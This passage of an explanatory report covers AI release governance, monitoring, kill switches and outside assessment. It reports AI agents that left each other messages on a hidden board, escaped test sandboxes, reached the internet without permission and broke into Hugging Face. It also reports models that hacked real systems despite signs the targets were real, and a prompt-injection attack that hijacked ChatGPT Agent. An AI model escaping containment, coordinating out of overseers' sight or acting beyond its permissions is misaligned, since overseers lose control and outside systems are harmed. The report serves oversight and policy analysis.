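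OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May, and also saw other agents reach the internet without permission. After the June alert, on-call staff let the tests continue. In early July, security staff erased the board while repairing the crashed package server, but the leaders of the response did not know how important the board was. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

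Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Between July 30 and September 9, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

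### Which group owned each fault

The companies have not said which teams were responsible, so the last column of this table is an inference from the usual division of work.

| Case | Fault | Group best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Tests designed for shorter tasks | Research and the testers |
| OpenAI's long-running model | A sandbox with a hole that a persistent model could find | Engineering |
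| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, and models that rarely gave up | Research |
| Hugging Face | One package server and one login shared by agents that were meant to be isolated | Engineering |
| Hugging Face | A warning in May that did not reach the people handling the July outage | The team that saw it, and operations |
| Anthropic's tests | An internet connection that should not have existed | Engineering |
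| Anthropic's tests | Models that carried on despite signs that their targets were real | Research |

Responsibility for the lost warning is the hardest to assign. One team knew that agents were leaving each other messages, and another knew that someone had taken over a server. Both teams could have done their own jobs properly without anyone connecting the two facts. METR's investigation does not establish who was responsible, because it did not cover OpenAI's response.

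A review before the tests restarted on July 7 would have given someone a reason to ask both teams what they knew. The example company already has a release owner for each version, and it could also name an owner for each large test. A test stopped because of unexpected behaviour should restart only after its owner has written down the cause and someone outside the project has agreed.

### A safety review at each stage

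OpenAI's older rules, summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), focused on release for all models except Critical ones. In November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and said a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of isolation. According to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, staff who use a model for real work may let it reach the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. Isolation then protects much less, so reviewers need evidence of how the model behaves with real access. Before external release, they also have to consider what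 people outside the company might try to make it do.

An incident in September suggests that the new monitoring works better than the isolation. On September 20, a model in training used an error in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, agents had been getting online for 11 days before OpenAI noticed. IT Home reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident.

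OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring, which alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken in. This is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

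OpenAI has not said how much evidence each review requires. The stages also need clear boundaries, or a model could stay in "research" while hundreds of employees use it every day. If a researcher asks a new model to repair software that the company depends on, that is staff use, even if the project is called research.

Staff use matters more as models do more of the companies' own work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's code. Such a model could introduce errors into experiments or into the tools that test its successor, and a malicious employee could misuse a version that lacks safeguards. California's law requires developers to review whether their protections are adequate before they use an advanced model extensively inside the company. But it sets no minimum standard, and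 the largest developers' regular reports on internal risks go to a state office and are not published.

Anthropic's published rules focus more on explaining staff use afterwards. Its Risk Reports must cover internally used models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. Anthropic says this includes, at a minimum, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If staff started using such a model between two reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

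A later analysis like this can teach a company more than prior approval, but it may come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for a separate analysis starts only when it recognises the greater risk. If staff started using the model on March 1 and Anthropic recognised the risk on March 20, the analysis could appear as late as April 19, after seven weeks of use. Apart from the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of relevant decisions, the policy does not describe a review before staff use. A company would do well to review a model before staff use, as OpenAI does, and follow up with an analysis like Anthropic's.

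The example company can use four approvals, most of which take little time.

| Stage | What the company must settle first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tests | No route from the test copy to real accounts, payments or the internet; who can stop a run | Head of the test group, after engineering has checked the connections |
| Staff use | Known faults, the real data and tools the agent can reach, and who reads the logs | Heads of the test group and operations |
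| Limited release | The complete review file, the size of the release and the conditions for stopping | The approving body |
| Full release | Results of the limited release | Two members of the approving body, or all of them if anyone has stopped the release |

The first check would be quick. An engineer could try to reach an outside website and the real payment software from inside the test copy, and record that both attempts failed. Repeating this check before every run might have revealed the wrong connection in Anthropic's tests.

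### Limited release to chosen customers

A company can limit a release by choosing who gets the model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI gave broader access by verifying applicants. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individual security specialists and hundreds of teams that protect important software. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive about security work.

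In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff about the request on June 24. The government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period." The request came out of talks with the White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and with science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand.

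A government may know things about a customer that OpenAI does not, such as a link to foreign intelligence. But if an approved customer misuses the model, the company and the government can each say that the other agreed. OpenAI could avoid some of this shifting of responsibility by recording its own decision on every customer and refusing any it would have turned down without the government's involvement.

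Releasing a model only to chosen customers limits misuse, but it is a poor way to find ordinary faults. Security specialists use a model differently from most people, and partners who worked hard to get early access may be patient with its mistakes. If the example company tried its new agent only with two friendly shoe retailers, it would learn nothing about how the agent handles journeys with several flights.

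### How long a canary release has to run

In a canary release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches for faults. The example company has about 333,000 conversations a day, so a 1 percent release covers about 3,300 of them.

Suppose the new version has a serious failure once in 10,000 conversations, ten times the company's limit. By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

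| Share of traffic | Time to reach 30,000 conversations | Serious failures expected in that time | Further failures if recognising the fault and restoring the old version takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 days | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 22 hours | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | About 2 hours | 3 | 33 |

On average, three customers suffer a serious failure in those 30,000 conversations, however quickly they take place. Going slowly means that fewer further conversations happen while staff work out what went wrong and undo it. It is realistic to allow a day for this, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours just to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025.

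The 1 percent release therefore avoids about 33 serious failures compared with an immediate full release. If each working day of delay costs $10,000 in lost savings, nine calendar days cost roughly $65,000. Assuming the fault exists, the delay is worth it if an average serious failure costs more than about $2,000. If only one new version in ten has such a fault, that threshold rises to about $20,000. A wrong refund would cost far less than that, but a leaked customer record might cost that much.

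The calculation changes for larger faults. A version that fails seriously once in 100 conversations would cause about 3,300 serious failures in a day at full traffic and 33 at 1 percent of traffic. Even if only one version in 20 were that bad, a one-day canary release would avoid an average of 165 failures for $10,000, or about $60 each, which is less than the $80 cost of one wrong refund.

The company should release the model to 1 percent of users for a day, then 10 percent for two days, then everyone. The first step catches obvious faults while few users are affected, and the second covers enough conversations to reveal rarer ones. Together, these two steps cover about 70,000 conversations.

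These steps cannot confirm that the agent meets its limit of one serious failure in 100,000 conversations. Confirming that would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure, or 90 days at 1 percent. The steps are also poor at finding a fault that affects only one customer. The airline whose refund routine failed once in 5,000 conversations has about 13,300 conversations a day. At 1 percent, the company would need about 112 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that fault at least once.

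### Conditions for stopping

A single serious failure is weak evidence against a new version of the agent. A version that fails at exactly the permitted rate has about a 50 percent chance of producing at least one serious failure over 70,000 conversations. If the company withdrew versions after the first serious failure, it would often withdraw acceptable ones, and staff might start explaining failures away to avoid that. If it withdraws them after the third, it has about a 3 percent chance of withdrawing a version that just meets the limit and a 97 percent chance of withdrawing one that fails ten times as often. The chance of withdrawing the worse version falls to about 92 percent if the grading program detects only four in five failures.

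The approving body should write the conditions down before the first customer gets the new version. For this release, operations would restore the old version if any of the following happened:

- a third serious failure in the first 70,000 conversations;
- one confirmed case of the agent giving a customer's data to someone else;
- vouchers in more than 15 percent of complaints for two days, the condition the members have already set;
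- an hour without working logs or a working grading program, because nobody could then see the other conditions being met.

The second condition is stricter than the target for failures in general because a leaked address can put someone in danger and the company cannot undo the leak.

### Faults that operations can add after approval

A full release does not end operations' part in the review. The model may stay the same for months, but staff keep changing the servers, the settings and the software that directs traffic. In August and early September 2025, three such faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic explained them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*:

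- From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of its requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31.
- On August 25, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on some servers. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or made obvious errors in code.
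- Also in late August, a change to the way Claude selects its next piece of text exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates software for the chips. As a result, Claude sometimes failed to consider the most probable choice.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety tests, and released changes to small canary groups first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still finish a test task. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they had few examples to examine.

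The size of the first fault explains part of the problem. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests and ruins every one of them, the average score falls by at most 0.8 points. A test of 500 tasks with a score of about 90 percent has an error bar of 2.6 points, so the drop would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Users could still notice the fault because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a person to the same faulty servers, so one user could get a run of bad answers while most others got none.

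Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other changes and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Continuous testing is the most useful, because a test on a separate copy would never pass through the faulty routing. But it would not catch everything. The faults in Claude Code the following spring were in the product around the model and took weeks to trace.

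The example company should give operations a fixed set of 200 conversations to replay every hour on each group of servers, and should score each group separately. If one group in ten is faulty and gets half its answers wrong, the average score falls by only about five points, while that group's own score falls by about half. Operations should also treat a new server type or a change in routing as a change to the approved version, and the affected teams must sign off again.

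### Who can withdraw a model without a meeting

During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had people who could review an alert and recommend stopping the tests, but in June they recommended letting the tests run. Having someone on call is therefore not enough, and what happens when that person is unsure matters at least as much.

In June, the tests were left running despite doubt, but OpenAI changed this in August. If its monitoring now detects a probable breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

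OpenAI has also made research work easier to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company announced in November. Every research job gets a number, and the software that runs the models checks whether the job still has permission to continue. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the job can no longer get output from a model. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can give the order, and that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has been used or how many alarms were false. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to decide to stop a job, and in July that decision took far longer than the shutdown would have.

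At the example company, the on-call operations engineer should be able to restore the previous version alone at any hour, and so should the head of the test group or the head's deputy. Software should restore it automatically when any one of the numerical conditions is met. Each customer's manager should be able to switch off that customer's agent. Returning a withdrawn version to service should require the approving body's consent, so that the person under most pressure to reverse the withdrawal cannot do it alone.

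Suppose an alarm late in the evening suggests one serious failure in 100 conversations at full traffic, or about 139 an hour. If the engineer acts within half an hour, there are about 70 failures. If the engineer has to wait 12 hours for a morning meeting, there are nearly 1,700. If each failure costs $80, the longer wait adds about $128,000. Going back to the old version for a day when there was no need costs about $10,000, so the engineer should act even if nine alarms in ten are false. The company also has to make clear that nobody will be punished for a false alarm raised in good faith, or the engineer will call a manager first.

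Someone who knows what triggers automatic withdrawal could stage failures to force the company back to an older version. The older version may also have the same fault as the new one. For example, both might refund customers twice when the payment software is slow. The engineer on call therefore also needs to be able to remove a single permission, such as issuing refunds, and send the affected customers to staff while the agent continues to answer questions. Operations should practise both responses before each release, because a return to the old version that took four minutes in the spring may fail in the autumn if engineers have changed the order database since.

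## Having outsiders check the company's review

The example company pays the testers, auditor and approving body that check its releases, so an airline that buys the agent may want a second opinion from someone the company doesn't pay. An outsider can test the model, judge the company's argument that the model is safe enough, or audit whether staff followed the company's procedure. These three jobs need different access, and someone who has done one well may know almost nothing about the other two.

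### Testing, judging and auditing

The entries in this table are judgements about what each job requires.

| Job | Access | Independence | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | The release build, with and without safeguards, and enough time and computing power | Freedom to choose the tests and publish failures | Faults too rare for the sample, or of a kind nobody tried |
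| Judge the argument | The full review file, the raw results and the people who produced them | No stake in the release, and a reputation that a flattering review would damage | Whether the company supplied all the relevant evidence |
| Audit the procedure | Dated records of every release, staff messages and private interviews | Freedom to choose which releases and people to examine | Whether the procedure was any good |

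If an outside firm ran 3,000 conversations with the example company's agent and saw no serious failure, it could rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000, which is 100 times the company's limit. Outside testers are more useful for trying things the company never thought of. They also need to test the agent while it carries out tasks, because asking it about refunds wouldn't show whether it pays the same refund twice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

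A reviewer can overturn a result by checking the company's argument, without running any conversations. The company's claim about ordinary use rests on 1.2 million clean conversations and a grading program that catches four failures in five. Suppose the reviewer finds that the planted failures used to test the program were unusually easy to spot, and that it catches only three in five. The conversations then count as 720,000 instead of 960,000. They support a limit of one failure in 240,000 instead of one in 320,000, so they no longer show that the agent meets the required one in 316,000.

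An auditor who checks whether staff followed the review procedure has to look at enough releases. If staff skipped a required test in two of the year's 12 releases and the auditor picked four at random, the auditor would have a 42 percent chance of missing both. With so few releases, the auditor should check them all. Even a perfect audit of this kind would probably have found little wrong with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025, because the procedure didn't include a test for sycophancy.

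Outside checks carry risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, reported two security incidents of its own this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company therefore has good reasons to control what outsiders can reach and copy, but it can also use those controls to hide an embarrassing result.

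### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will examine part of OpenAI's work and will have access to some internal material.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
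| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader check of the monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December, without payment; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
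| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its review in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

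Two of Transluce's terms partly make up for these limits. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints to the committee directly. The committee may depend heavily on what management shows it, so evidence from another source could be valuable.

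Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for undermining control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it when staff used them, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

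Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says a team ignored an alarm for two days. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot access the logs, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. thezvi compares it to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well help make the models safer, but a buyer of OpenAI's models should not count its work as an independent opinion.

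### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

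Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This gives an employee who wants to report a skipped test good reason not to approach Apollo.

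Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the employees had improperly shared information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

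OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

How much the limits matter depends on what the outsider is checking. METR can search a training run for misbehaviour without reading anyone's messages, provided it gets the model's saved versions and the logs. An auditor checking the company's procedures would need those messages. Staff messages and interviews could reveal that a warning had failed to pass between teams, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, but no test of the model would reveal that.

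thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo and METR will mainly test models, and Transluce will judge some of the evidence behind OpenAI's argument. The third job is vacant.

Mother Jones also objects to OpenAI's power to approve the assessors' staff. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises are public. OpenAI needs to screen people who will handle unreleased models, but it could also use this power to reject a known critic. Each assessor could reduce that suspicion by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

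Outside reviewers may be as short of time as they are of access. Mother Jones reports that METR's team spent six days in total at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic has gone further with at least one evaluator, METR. On October 15 it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of models, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material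 and some details of model architecture.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator. Only METR is at the top level, and it can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish without approval. Those at the bottom level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Independently evaluated" in a system card may therefore refer to any of these levels, so it helps to know which one the evaluator had.

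Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise in how tests can mislead and should hold no equity in the company. Evaluators' access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, since the company can presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator with other funding can more easily refuse poor terms. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

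Anthropic's policy has separate rules for outsiders who judge its argument. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic revised that threshold in July 2026, which also affects when an outside review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

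A reviewer receives the report, with only legally necessary redactions, and comments on its reasoning, its evidence, any disagreements and what the public version omits. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board receives the report, which the two executives have approved beforehand. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier but has not committed to doing so.

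An outside reviewer needs access to the company's documents and staff. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, which lets readers see where they have to trust METR. METR still had to trust that nobody had left out an important document.

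About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. By design, the check does not assess whether the company's decisions were good. With a Risk Report every three to six months, each check would cover two to four reports.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI listed both among the outside testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

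OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, in one such test, CAISI's specialists found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

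A team that knew only conventional security or only AI might have stopped at the first conclusion. The timing is less encouraging, because CAISI used its early access to learn how the product worked but attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. A company that wants government testing to inform its release decision has to give the testers a finished build and wait for their results before releasing it.

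Unlike private testers, government testers do not need the company's business, and they may know things about attackers that no private firm does. But they concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a retailer would learn little about refunds from their findings. A voluntary testing agreement also gives them no power to stop a release, though the US government has other powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

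### Which rules bind

Four sets of rules affect how the largest developers organise this work.

| Rules | Force | Internal organisation | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, though the AI Act's duties behind it are law | Says who must oversee, own, monitor and assure risk | Expects outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | They must describe how they use outsiders, and report how far outsiders were involved |
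| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Safety teams by December 31, 2026 | Outside auditors by the same date |

The EU Code is the most specific about organisation. Its eighth commitment assigns four responsibilities. A body such as a board committee oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive supports and monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, so someone in charge of both research and safety, as Mia Glaese became at OpenAI in July, could not hold that role. The Code also requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

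A company can decline to sign the Code and show in another way that it meets the AI Act. The Act still requires any provider of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risk, among other things.

California's law, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets each company decide how to organise development and review but requires it to follow what it has published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can limit these duties by wording its commitments cautiously. For example, OpenAI says in its framework for this law that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, so it could solicit none without breaking the framework. OpenAI does commit to assessing the whole framework at least once a year and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

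New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's normally allows 15 days. Neither law sets a failure rate or requires an outsider's approval before a release. The example company, which adapts another developer's model, would probably not be covered by either law.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against, and may spend that month learning how each company works.

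OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments would be a poor substitute for an audit of OpenAI's controls, since none of the assessors has the job of auditing them. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

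### Grades based on public evidence

People without any access can still compare what companies publish. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

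| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Risk ownership and independent oversight are graded separately, under safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a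 release without the executives' agreement.

Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. This year's questions covered financial and other ties to each outside evaluator. The reviewers found that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited their evaluators' independence, and that other companies disclosed little about evaluators' freedom to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to staff use. It said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. If a model can cause harm during staff use, that testing finishes too late to protect the first people exposed to it.

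The reviewers also concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. They credited Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for their work on safety teams, although neither company has published a safety framework.

The institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just publishes little. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, so small differences between scores are not very meaningful. OpenAI's overall grade appears as a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI also shared the top grade for risk assessment, based on evidence collected about five weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The index can help a buyer decide what to ask a supplier, but it is weak evidence about any particular release.

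### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Much of this system depends on promises that nobody can enforce, so companies' record on earlier promises matters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight commitments from 2023. The average company earned about half the available points. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The researchers could score only what was public, so some of these companies may have had good security that they did not describe.

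One of those commitments was to publish a report on every significant new model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card and Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some people argued that Google had kept its word, because the companies had not included a deadline in the commitment. A deadline is one of the details that would have let outsiders establish a breach.

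Companies have stuck less firmly to their promises to pause development than to their promises to publish documents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Publishing a document takes a few weeks of work, while pausing could make a company lose its lead, so a good record of publishing is weak evidence that a company would pause.

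"Employee-like access" had a similar weakness, because Altman did not define it. Ten days after his promise, OpenAI published principles for assessors, in which it covered four areas of work and asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it needs a fixed end date. Otherwise, the company could postpone an unwelcome report by continuing to work on the repair.

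A company that wants outsiders to believe its promise can write it like a test requirement. The example company might promise its airline customers that an outside auditor they choose will, by March 31, read the records of all 12 of the year's releases and interview any staff the auditor names, with no manager present, and will send them the findings within the following 30 days. Any of the airlines could then tell on May 1 whether the company had kept its promise.

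### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its four assessors. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). ITPro quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

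The state still has to prove these allegations. The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what California counts as an incident, since a blocked attempt to reach the internet is much less serious than a break-in. OpenAI has already published a good deal about the Hugging Face attack, including warnings that its staff missed, so the dispute will probably be about whether the company should have foreseen the attack and whether its precautions were reasonable. OpenAI can point to the monitoring and the rules for stopping tests that it introduced in August, but it introduced them only after the attack.

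Through the case, the state could also get information that no invited assessor can demand. It can ask the court to order the company to hand over messages and records, and can question employees under oath. These powers could help it find out whether staff followed the company's own rules, which OpenAI's four assessors do not check. But a court looks at events long after they happened, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make a company's lawyers more reluctant to let the next assessor read its internal messages.
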